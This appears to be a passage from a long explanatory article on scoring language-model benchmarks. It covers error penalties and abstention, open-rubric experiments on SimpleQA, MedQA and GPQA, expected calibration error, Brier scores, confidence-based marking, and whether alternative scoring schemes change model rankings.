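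GPT-4o leads until the penalty reaches about 0.38, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads above that. For o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the order changes at a penalty of only 0.08. The models were not told about any penalty and might have abstained more if they had been, so the calculation shows how much the ranking depends on L but doesn't predict how the models would score on a test with that rule.

Neither ranking is right for everyone. Someone who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, while someone who cannot would prefer the model that makes fewer errors. If a developer publishes the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions, readers can work out the score for whatever penalty suits them. Kalai and colleagues instead propose using open rubrics, which state the penalty along with the question, and testing each model at several penalties.

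### A leaderboard is also a contest

The threshold L/(1+L) maximizes a test-taker's expected score, but a developer may care more about finishing first, which can call for a different policy. Suppose that L = 1 and a model is one point behind a rival's final score with two questions left, each of which it has a 40% chance of getting right. Answering both lowers its expected score by 0.4 but gives it a 16% chance of overtaking the rival, while abstaining gives it no chance. A leader can have the opposite incentive. With a one-point lead and one question left, it can guarantee a win by abstaining, even though answering with 60% confidence would raise its expected score.

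The same problem affects tests that ask for probabilities. A proper scoring rule gives test-takers their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score under such a rule and whether they beat another forecaster. They showed that a competitive forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than those they believe. A forecaster with well-calibrated beliefs can therefore look overconfident.

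*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Exaggerating quadruples her chance of winning but lowers her expected score under the quadratic rule (1 minus the squared error) only from 0.84 to about 0.82.

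Competitors have behaved this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. He modelled his rivals' likely submissions as well as the games, and looked for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty the strictly best policy. They propose a lottery that gives more accurate forecasters a higher chance of winning. As the number of independent events grows, the probability that their method picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 1.

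Both papers are about forecasters who choose their reports with rivals in mind. A language model usually has no information about its rivals' scores during a test, so any pressure to do the same would have to come from developers who train or select models for their rank. The size of the benchmark also limits what they could gain by taking risks. At L = 1, a model that answers ten questions with a 40% chance of being right on each has about a one-in-six chance of gaining points. With 1,000 such questions, it would lose 200 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 31, so a gain would be almost impossible.

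## Whether models follow a stated penalty

A model can adjust to an error penalty during a test only if it knows about the penalty. Exams for people usually state the marking rule, but testers of language models have traditionally applied penalties only when scoring the answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule alongside the question. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions will be scored, and "closed rubric" otherwise. In experiments with stated penalties, models have generally adjusted in the right direction, but by much less than the penalties warranted.

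### What an open rubric tells the model

For a penalty of 1, Kalai and colleagues suggest adding the instruction "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", followed by advice to abstain if the chance of being right is below 50%. For ordinary accuracy scoring, they suggest "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". A model that guesses when given the second instruction is following it, so its guesses are not a sign of overconfidence.

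They want testers to add such instructions to existing benchmarks, because they think a few separate new tests will not help while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. They would also run each model at several penalties to see whether it abstains more as the penalty rises. A model that declined the same third of the questions at every penalty might score well at one of them, but it would fail this test.

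In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues stated each penalty for an error as the equivalent credit for abstaining. A small trial with the penalty stated directly suggested similar results.

### The four-model case study

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the questions first without a rubric, then with rubrics for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models ran on default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. It is uncertain whether the study used GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, because a copy of the instructions for rerunning it, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but gives the same total cost as the article.

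The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads the question and both answers, and judges whether the answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the first answer stands. If not, the software replies "I don't know".

Comparing a model's two answers works to the extent that a model making up an answer gives a different one the next time. When the rubric set no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining could not improve the score, so the model chose the better of its two answers.

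The table shows each model's average score per question without the consistency check and then with it:

| Model | Unstated, penalty 0 | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
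| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

All 16 changes are statistically significant. The first column is ordinary accuracy, and there the check lowered every model's score. A developer who chose between methods by accuracy would therefore reject it, even though it prevented more errors than it cost in right answers. The first two columns together give the approximate trade-off per 100 questions:

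| Model | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Penalty at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

In the second column, the check raised all four scores even though the models did not know about the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile, although Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a case for open rubrics.

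Stating the rule also raised the models' scores, even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.03. Comparing these scores with what the models would have earned by answering everything shows how much abstaining helped. A model that answers every question and gets a share a of them right has a net score of 2a − 1. Based on the accuracy each model reached when told to guess, this score would be 0.42 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0 for GPT-5, −0.02 for Grok 4 and −0.08 for Claude Opus 4.5. Abstaining therefore added about 0.04 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the other three.

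Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess also raised its accuracy, from 37% to 46%. It had left about a third of the questions unanswered when given no added instruction, so the 37% score understated how many it could answer correctly.

### Two smaller models change places

The effect of a stated rule is clearest in GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the pair whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier. Kalai and colleagues ran both again with the rubric that sets no penalty:

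| Model | Rubric | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini went from 4.6 points behind o4-mini to 1.6 points ahead. Its earlier deficit came from abstaining, not from knowing less.

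When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62% of the test that it had previously declined, but gained only 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly one in eleven of the additional answers was right. When it could decline to answer, 43% of its answers were right. It had therefore been declining mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong. The change shows that it could follow a rule that set no penalty for wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues report no results for this pair with a positive penalty, which would be the harder test.

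### Worse than never answering

Kalai and colleagues found that, under positive penalties, the four larger models abstained more as the threshold rose "in all cases but one". Yet without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than they would have done by answering "I don't know" to every question.

A negative score has an exact meaning here. If a model gets a share c of the questions right and a share w wrong, then

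$$c - Lw < 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

When told to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, the models were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered. With the 90% threshold, they were right on fewer than 90%. A model that estimated its chances accurately and followed the rule would have exceeded the threshold on average, because it would have answered only when its chance of being right was above the threshold.

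Faulty answer keys may account for some of the loss. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, which documents a version of the test built on UK AISI's framework, lists noisy and incorrect labels among SimpleQA's limitations. Heavy penalties magnify the effect of these errors. At a penalty of 9, a model that answered every question correctly would score below zero if more than 10% of the keys were wrong. That threshold falls to about 1% at a penalty of 100. It is 25% at a penalty of 3, so bad keys are unlikely to explain four negative scores there.

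### Varying the points on multiple-choice exams

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on MedQA, MMLU and GPQA. One prompt only asked for an answer. Another stated the points for right and wrong answers, told the model to score as high as possible, and let it reply "N" to refuse for zero points. The researchers wrote three versions of each prompt and averaged the results.

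The table gives the average score of the six models before and after they received the rule. A perfect score is 1, and refusing every question scores 0.

| Points, right / wrong | Threshold | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −8 | 89% | −0.62 → −0.57 | −0.41 → −0.36 | −3.66 → −3.47 |
| 1 / −4 | 80% | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.22 → 0.23 | −1.59 → −1.52 |
| 4 / −1 | 20% | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
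| 8 / −1 | 11% | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.41 → 0.40 |

With high penalties, stating the rule improved the score in 34 of the 36 combinations of model, exam and penalty, but the gains were tiny. On GPQA at a penalty of 8, refusing every question would still have scored about 3.5 points more per question. With low penalties, scores fell slightly because models sometimes refused. Refusing was always a mistake at those penalties, because the most likely of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right and the thresholds for answering were 20% and 11%. The plain prompt offered no way to refuse, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of the rule and the refusal option.

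Wu and colleagues also tried an extreme scoring rule in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Under this rule, refusing is the safest choice whatever the model knows. On GPQA, the models they tested refused only 6% to 42% of the time.

The models could reason about bets when they had no exam question to answer. Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a blind choice among four boxes, worded in 100 different ways, and kept the same payoffs. Under the extreme rule, models refused between 93% and 99% of the time, and they nearly always refused under the other rules that made a random choice a losing bet. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models could weigh gains and losses but failed to do so while also answering a question and judging their confidence in the answer.

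To test this, the researchers split the work into separate calls in which the model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. At a penalty of 8, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA, from −0.57 to −0.16 on MedQA and from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU. Listing the same steps in a single prompt seldom helped. Separate calls also made the models too cautious when the penalty was small. On MedQA, with 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average score fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

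### Penalties of up to 100

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) concluded more harshly in *Honesty over Accuracy* that prompts leave frontier models "effectively penalty-blind". They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 and a control prompt that mentioned no penalty. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 problems), MedQA (1,273) and GPQA (448). Every prompt allowed "I don't know", which appeared as a fifth option on MedQA and GPQA. The penalty prompts also stated the scoring and told the model to maximise its expected reward.

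On MedQA, no model abstained under any prompt in about 70,000 replies. Between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. On GSM8K, abstention stayed near zero and the error rate hardly changed as the penalty rose.

How irrational this was depends on the penalty. A model that answers every MedQA question and gets 6% wrong scores 0.94 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.64 at a penalty of 5, far better than the 0 it would get by always abstaining. At a penalty of 100, it scores −5.06. Answering everything is then better than always abstaining only if the model is right more than 99% of the time, and none of the models was that accurate.

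Results differed on GPQA, the hardest of the three sets. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.91% in the control to 20.76% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. Several other models also abstained more. "Penalty-blind" therefore describes the MedQA results well but is too strong for GPQA, where models responded to the penalty, but too weakly.

Mohamadi and colleagues also print examples of the models' reasoning. In one, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called a GSM8K question about two salaries ambiguous, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then answered anyway. The scorer marked its answer, $99,076.92, wrong. The example does show a model abandoning its own cautious plan, but the error may not be the model's. Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary then rose by 40%. If hers rose by 40% too, the total is

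$$1.4 \times \left(40{,}000 + \frac{40{,}000}{1.3}\right) \approx 99{,}076.92,$$

which is exactly what the model answered. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 worried about the wording of a question at a penalty of 25 and abstained, although the problem only required adding 7, 21 and 12 kittens. Individual transcripts can thus make a model look reckless or prudent when the score gives little support for either description.

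### Why the studies seem to disagree

Kalai and colleagues found that models abstain more when told about a penalty, and Mohamadi and colleagues found that they mostly don't. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways that affect abstention.

One difference between the studies is how hard their questions were. The models in the case study got between 46% and 71% of SimpleQA right when told to guess, while those tested on GSM8K got 85% to 96%. Answers to the harder set are more likely to be wrong, so there is more reason to abstain. In Mohamadi's own study, models abstained mainly on GPQA, where baseline accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%.

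The complete absence of abstention on MedQA may reflect the response format as well as a failure to adjust to the penalty. SimpleQA has no option list, so a model can decline in its own words. On MedQA, it had to pick "I don't know" from a list that also held four plausible diagnoses or treatments. In the experiments described earlier, models seldom chose such options on medical exams, even without a penalty.

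Newer models may also follow rubrics better. The case study shares no models or questions with the other two studies, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models, the questions or the wording. In all three studies, though, models abstained too little when errors were penalized very heavily. At the highest penalty in each study, most models would have scored better by never answering.

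### Not knowing the odds and not acting on them

A model can score below zero because it is overconfident or because it doesn't follow the stated penalty. Suppose two models lose 3 points for each wrong answer, so they should answer only when their confidence is above 75%. Each has a 60% chance of being right on every question. The first estimates its chance at 95%, so it follows the rule by answering. The second correctly estimates its chance at 60% but answers anyway. Both average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points per question, although only the first is miscalibrated.

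Kalai and colleagues call the negative scores in their case study "strong overconfidence". The label is fair if choosing to answer counts as showing confidence, but they did not ask the models how sure they were, so the scores could reflect either fault. In the consistency check, answering twice and comparing the results added between 0.03 and 0.12 points per question, even when the models had been told that an error would lose a point. The models' answers therefore contained information about their chances of being right that the models had not used, or could not access, when answering once.

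The study by Wu and colleagues can better separate overconfidence from failure to act on the rule. Their extreme rule offered no reward for a correct answer, so even a badly overconfident model had nothing to gain by answering. Models that answered most of the GPQA questions anyway were failing to act on the rule. These models refused the equivalent bet on boxes, which confirms that they could apply the rule in a simpler setting.

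Models' poor estimates of their chances of being right also played a part. When GPT-4o estimated its confidence and made its decision in separate calls, its GPQA score was −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4. It must have refused most questions at the higher penalty and answered most at the lower one, which would happen if it usually rated its confidence between 80% and 89%, the thresholds for answering at penalties of 4 and 8. Its accuracy, calculated from its score under the plain prompt, was only about 52%. The confidence estimates may not fully explain the results, because models sometimes decided without calculating the expected score. Wu and colleagues quote a reply in which a model refused to answer at 95% confidence because the possible loss of 8 points looked too large, even though answering had an expected gain of 0.55 points.

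If a model's confidence estimates are accurate but it doesn't follow the rule, software can collect each estimate and withhold any answer whose estimate is below the threshold. This doesn't help if the estimate is 85% when the true chance is 52%. To find out which problem a model has, a tester needs to collect its confidence as well as its decision.

### Users rarely state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it must be before answering. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions points but keep guessing in ordinary conversation, which would raise its open-rubric scores without helping most users. Testers can guard against this by also reporting the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions when the questions are asked without a stated rubric, as the case study did.

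Stated thresholds can still be useful despite this objection, because without one it is unclear how often a model should abstain. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues describe it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty greater than zero fits that ranking, so the ranking is compatible with a threshold of 1% or 99%. An open rubric gives the model a definite standard to meet. A company that builds a medical or legal product on a model could also write a threshold into its standing instructions, even if its customers never state one.

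Ordinary users are more likely to set a threshold in words than as a percentage. The birthday question described earlier, for example, asks for a date only if the model knows it. A phrase like "only if you know", or a question about a drug dose, tests whether a model can work out the stakes as well as adjust to them, whereas a stated percentage tests only the adjustment. Kalai and colleagues suggest that closed rubrics could measure the ability to work out the stakes if each question had a penalty that fits its context, though they note that different harms are difficult to assess.

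The AA-Omniscience prompt described earlier is a vague instruction of this kind, and the benchmark also covers models released after the three studies. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, according to Artificial Analysis, so its score would stay above zero even at a penalty of 9. Claude Fable 5.1, with about 68% right and 22% wrong, would score just above zero at a penalty of 3 and far below it at 9. These calculations rescore answers that the models gave without knowing the penalty, and the questions differ from SimpleQA's. The results suggest that some late-2026 models are selective enough to do well under heavy penalties, but they don't show whether those models would behave differently if told that the penalty was 1 instead of 9.

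## What happens to calibration when a model must choose

A chosen letter alone doesn't show how well calibrated a model is, so a tester also has to collect a confidence figure with each answer. In the one experiment that asked the same models the same questions with and without options, the gap between confidence and accuracy was much smaller with options, mainly because they made the questions easier, while the models' confidence hardly changed.

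### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of that gap. The tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

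| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points | 4 |
| 75% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 20 points | 8 |
| 45% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 20 points | 4 |

The ECE is 16 points, or 0.16. Average confidence is 77% and overall accuracy is 69%, a difference of only 8 points, because the model's underconfidence in the last group partly offsets its overconfidence in the others. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel between groups in the ECE, but it also doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

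ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whose MMLU results appeared earlier, use ten confidence ranges of equal width, such as 70% to 80%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten groups with equal numbers of answers. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

A model can also have a perfect ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every question, its ECE is zero, but those scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

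### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids this weakness. For a question with several options, it adds up the squared differences between each option's reported probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

It is a proper scoring rule, so a test-taker does best on average by reporting what it believes. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the test-taker really gives option i, and $q_i$ the probability it reports. The expected loss is

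$$\sum_i p_i\Bigl[(1-q_i)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} q_j^2\Bigr] = 1 - 2\sum_i p_i q_i + \sum_i q_i^2 = \Bigl(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Bigr) + \sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2.$$

The first bracket depends only on the beliefs, so no report can change it. The last sum is zero if every $q_i$ equals $p_i$ and positive otherwise. Honest reporting therefore gives the lowest expected loss.

On the glucose question, where the model's beliefs are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, four possible reports have these expected losses:

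| Reported probabilities | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.70 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.75 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.15 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1.20 |

The first, third and fourth reports have the same expected accuracy, but the Brier score penalizes the exaggeration. This also makes the Brier score a candidate for a training reward.

Some tests record only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. The Brier loss is then the squared difference between that confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first always reports 60% confidence, while the second reports 90% on 60 questions (54 right) and 15% on the other 40 (6 right). Both have an ECE of zero, but their average Brier losses are 0.24 and about 0.11. The second model's loss is lower because its confidence separates answers that are likely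 to be right from those that are not.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna et al., 2026) uses a standard method to split the Brier score into calibration error and resolution, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, both models have zero calibration error, but resolution is 0 for the first and 0.135 for the second.

### Confidence-based marking

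A test can reward calibration without asking for probabilities. In confidence-based marking, a scheme from education, the test-taker gives one answer and labels its confidence low, medium or high. Let p be the chance that the answer is right:

| Confidence label | Right | Wrong | Expected marks | At p = 40% | At p = 70% | At p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | p | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
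| Medium | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| High | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | −2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Medium beats low when 4p − 2 > p, which means p is above 2/3 (about 67%). High beats medium when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p is above 80%. A model with accurate confidence would label its glucose answer "low" and earn 0.4 marks on average. A model that assigned the same answer a 97% chance of being right would label it "high" and lose 2.4 marks on average.

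Confidence-based marking deducts nothing for a wrong answer given with low confidence, so, as with accuracy scoring, the test-taker never has a reason to leave a blank. Unlike accuracy scoring, it penalises overconfidence, but it checks calibration at only two points and cannot distinguish a model that is 85% sure from one that is 99% sure.

### Does a list of options harm calibration?

Early evidence suggested that lettered options were good for calibration. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested four models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and measured their confidence by the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and many other multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

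This result depended on showing the model the options, because a list lets it put all its probability for an answer on one letter. Without a list, a model that is confident about who the first American president was may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of either phrase is lower than the model's confidence in the answer.

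But a list also makes the task easier, because the model only has to compare the options. Suppose that, without a list, a model would give the four glucose answers probabilities of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, leaving 50% for other answers. Rescaling these four to add up to 100% gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The 40% is reasonable if the list always includes the right answer. If half of such lists left out the right answer and the model still reported 40%, it would be right only 20% of the time.

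Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help. The good calibration on ordinary lists therefore depended partly on the correct answer always being listed. Most of the models were also pure text predictors, without the instruction tuning that tends to harm calibration.

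#### The same questions with and without options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first as open questions and then with the right answer and three wrong ones listed in random order. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong answers, which had to be plausible and of the same type as the right one. If the right answer was a date, for example, the wrong ones had to be dates too.

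| Model | Right: open → options | ECE: open → options | Accuracy plus ECE: open → options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% → 44% | 0.810 → 0.361 | 86% → 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% → 46% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 82% |

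Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all six models when they were given answer choices. Chhikara concludes that the choices improve the match between confidence and accuracy by providing external constraints. On this evidence, option lists do not in themselves make models look worse calibrated.

The last column suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that the options closed the gap by raising accuracy towards the models' existing confidence. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was about 80% to 86% on the open questions and 77% to 82% with options. Each model's confidence fell by six points at most, while its accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points. These estimates are rough, since some models left open questions unanswered and GPT-4o was probably not overconfident in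 every group once it had options.

The options also nearly eliminated abstention. GPT-4o left 7.9% of the open questions unanswered, and Gemma 2 9B left 33.3%. With options, these shares fell to 0.02% and 1.8%. The change of format therefore discouraged abstention while improving measured calibration, which is strong evidence that the two should be treated separately.

When GPT-4o was given a list of options instead of an open question, it went from wrong to right on 1,569 questions and from right to wrong on 137. The improvement in calibration varied by subject. Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.72 to 0.22 on questions about people but only from 0.64 to 0.32 on questions about places.

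#### Difficulty matters more than format

Newer models show a similar contrast between open and closed tests, though the two tests use different questions. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked 12 models for an answer and a confidence figure. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA, which is open, and from 2.6% to 14.2% on MedQA, which is multiple choice. The models got at most 33% of SimpleQA right and at least 75% of MedQA, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of providing answer options from the effect of question difficulty.

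Their third test helps, because it has no options and some models found it easy. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the results for three models were:

| Model | Right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 Mini | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 75.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 73.8% |

The first two models had low ECE on open questions, so a model doesn't need a list of answer choices to be well calibrated. GPT-4o's accuracy was 21% on SimpleQA, 91% on MedQA and 12% on AIME. Adding its ECE gives 92%, 95% and 86%, which would be its average confidence if it was consistently overconfident. It seems to have been highly confident on all three tests but well calibrated only on MedQA, where most of its answers were correct.

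Kadavath and colleagues found no obvious link between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in their largest collection. They measured confidence using the probabilities that models with little further training assigned to answer letters, whereas GPT-4o had to state its confidence as a number. The difference in results may therefore come from the models or from how confidence was measured.

#### How much of the score comes from the list

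In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimated how much models gain by ruling out poor options. They took several questions about the same passage or topic, combined all the options into one list, and told the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should do as well as before, but one that relied on rejecting the three wrong options written for one question now has many more to reject.

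Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. On QuALITY, a reading test, accuracy fell by 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The length of the list did not cause the drop, since all the text models did at least as well on QuALITY as on ordinary multiple choice when the wrong options were replaced with answers to unrelated questions.

Eltahir and colleagues' results bear on calibration, although they did not measure confidence. Listing the answer options raises accuracy more for weak models than for strong ones on the same questions. If confidence is the same with and without the list, the list will hide more overconfidence in the weaker models. A low ECE on a multiple-choice exam is therefore poor evidence about how a model will behave when a user asks an open question.

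### Do other scoring schemes change the ranking?

If accuracy leaves out confidence and partial knowledge, a scheme that includes them might rank models differently. *Check The Scoreboard*, published in August 2026, tests this with 31 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of three exams: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). They marked each exam by accuracy and by six alternatives:

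- negative marking, with a penalty of 1/(n − 1) and an option to abstain;
- confidence-based marking, with the marks given above;
- elimination, in which the model crosses out options it thinks are wrong;
- elimination with a penalty for crossing out the right answer;
- probability allocation, in which the model divides 100% among the options and the Brier score marks the result;
- answering until correct, in which the model keeps trying and earns less with each attempt.

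The last scheme rewards a model for ranking the options well. On a four-option question, it gives 1 point for a correct answer on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the last. On the glucose question, trying the options in order of probability has an expected score of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The order would still be A, B, C, D if the model had given B, C and D nearly equal probabilities, so this scheme also doesn't measure how large the probabilities are.

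The next table shows how closely each scheme's ranking agrees with the ranking by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The first row is a control, for which the researchers only reworded the ordinary prompt. *Check The Scoreboard* gives the ARC figures, and the others are calculated from its published rankings.

| Scheme | ARC | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
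|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reworded prompt | 0.93 | ~0.99 | ~0.99 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 | ~0.95 | ~0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 | ~0.97 | ~0.94 |
| Elimination | 0.80 | ~0.93 | ~0.93 |
| Elimination with penalty | 0.80 | ~0.94 | ~0.93 |
| Probability allocation | 0.86 | ~0.90 | ~0.81 |
| Answering until correct | 0.86 | ~0.90 | ~0.78 |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking ranked the models in nearly the same order as accuracy did. On ARC, they changed the order no more than rewording the prompt did. The other schemes changed the order more, though the low figures for elimination on ARC call for some caution, because 23 of the 31 models had accuracies between 95% and 98% and tiny differences could change their order.

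#### What moved the models

Some of the changes in rank may reflect trouble with the response format, not calibration. Under probability allocation, GLM-4.6 fell from 14th to 30th on ARC and from 13th to 30th on MMLU, and the researchers don't explain why. Without that model, the correlations would rise to about 0.91 and 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B scored exactly zero on ARC under this scheme, while the much smaller 8B version scored 0.75. The larger model probably gave its probabilities in a form the software couldn't use.

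Other changes in ranking might be expected from a proper scoring rule. On SuperGPQA, Command R7B ranked last by accuracy, with 15% of its answers correct, but 12th under probability allocation. A weak model can protect its score by spreading its probabilities across the options. On a ten-option question, giving each option 10% has a Brier loss of 0.90, while putting 100% on one option that has a 15% chance of being right has an expected loss of 1.70.

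The prompt for probability allocation may also have encouraged exaggerated confidence. It included the fact that more weight on the correct answer would raise a model's score, but not that honest probabilities give the best expected score. A model that followed the prompt literally might have put all the probability on the option it ranked highest.

#### Does accuracy misrank models?

These results weaken the claim that accuracy misranks models because it ignores abstention and confidence. With the usual exam penalty, the ranking hardly changed. Models seldom abstained on ARC and MMLU, so the penalty had little effect. The penalty was also small. On a question with ten options it is 1/9, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10%. On SimpleQA, by contrast, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini swapped ranks at a slightly smaller penalty because one abstained far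 more than the other.

Individual models' results can change a lot even when the correlation is high. Under negative marking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 15th to 24th on MMLU, and its score dropped from 0.867 to 0.767. A model that answered every question and got 86.7% right would have scored about 0.82. The rest of the drop must have come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstaining on questions it could usually answer, or answering less accurately under the new prompt.

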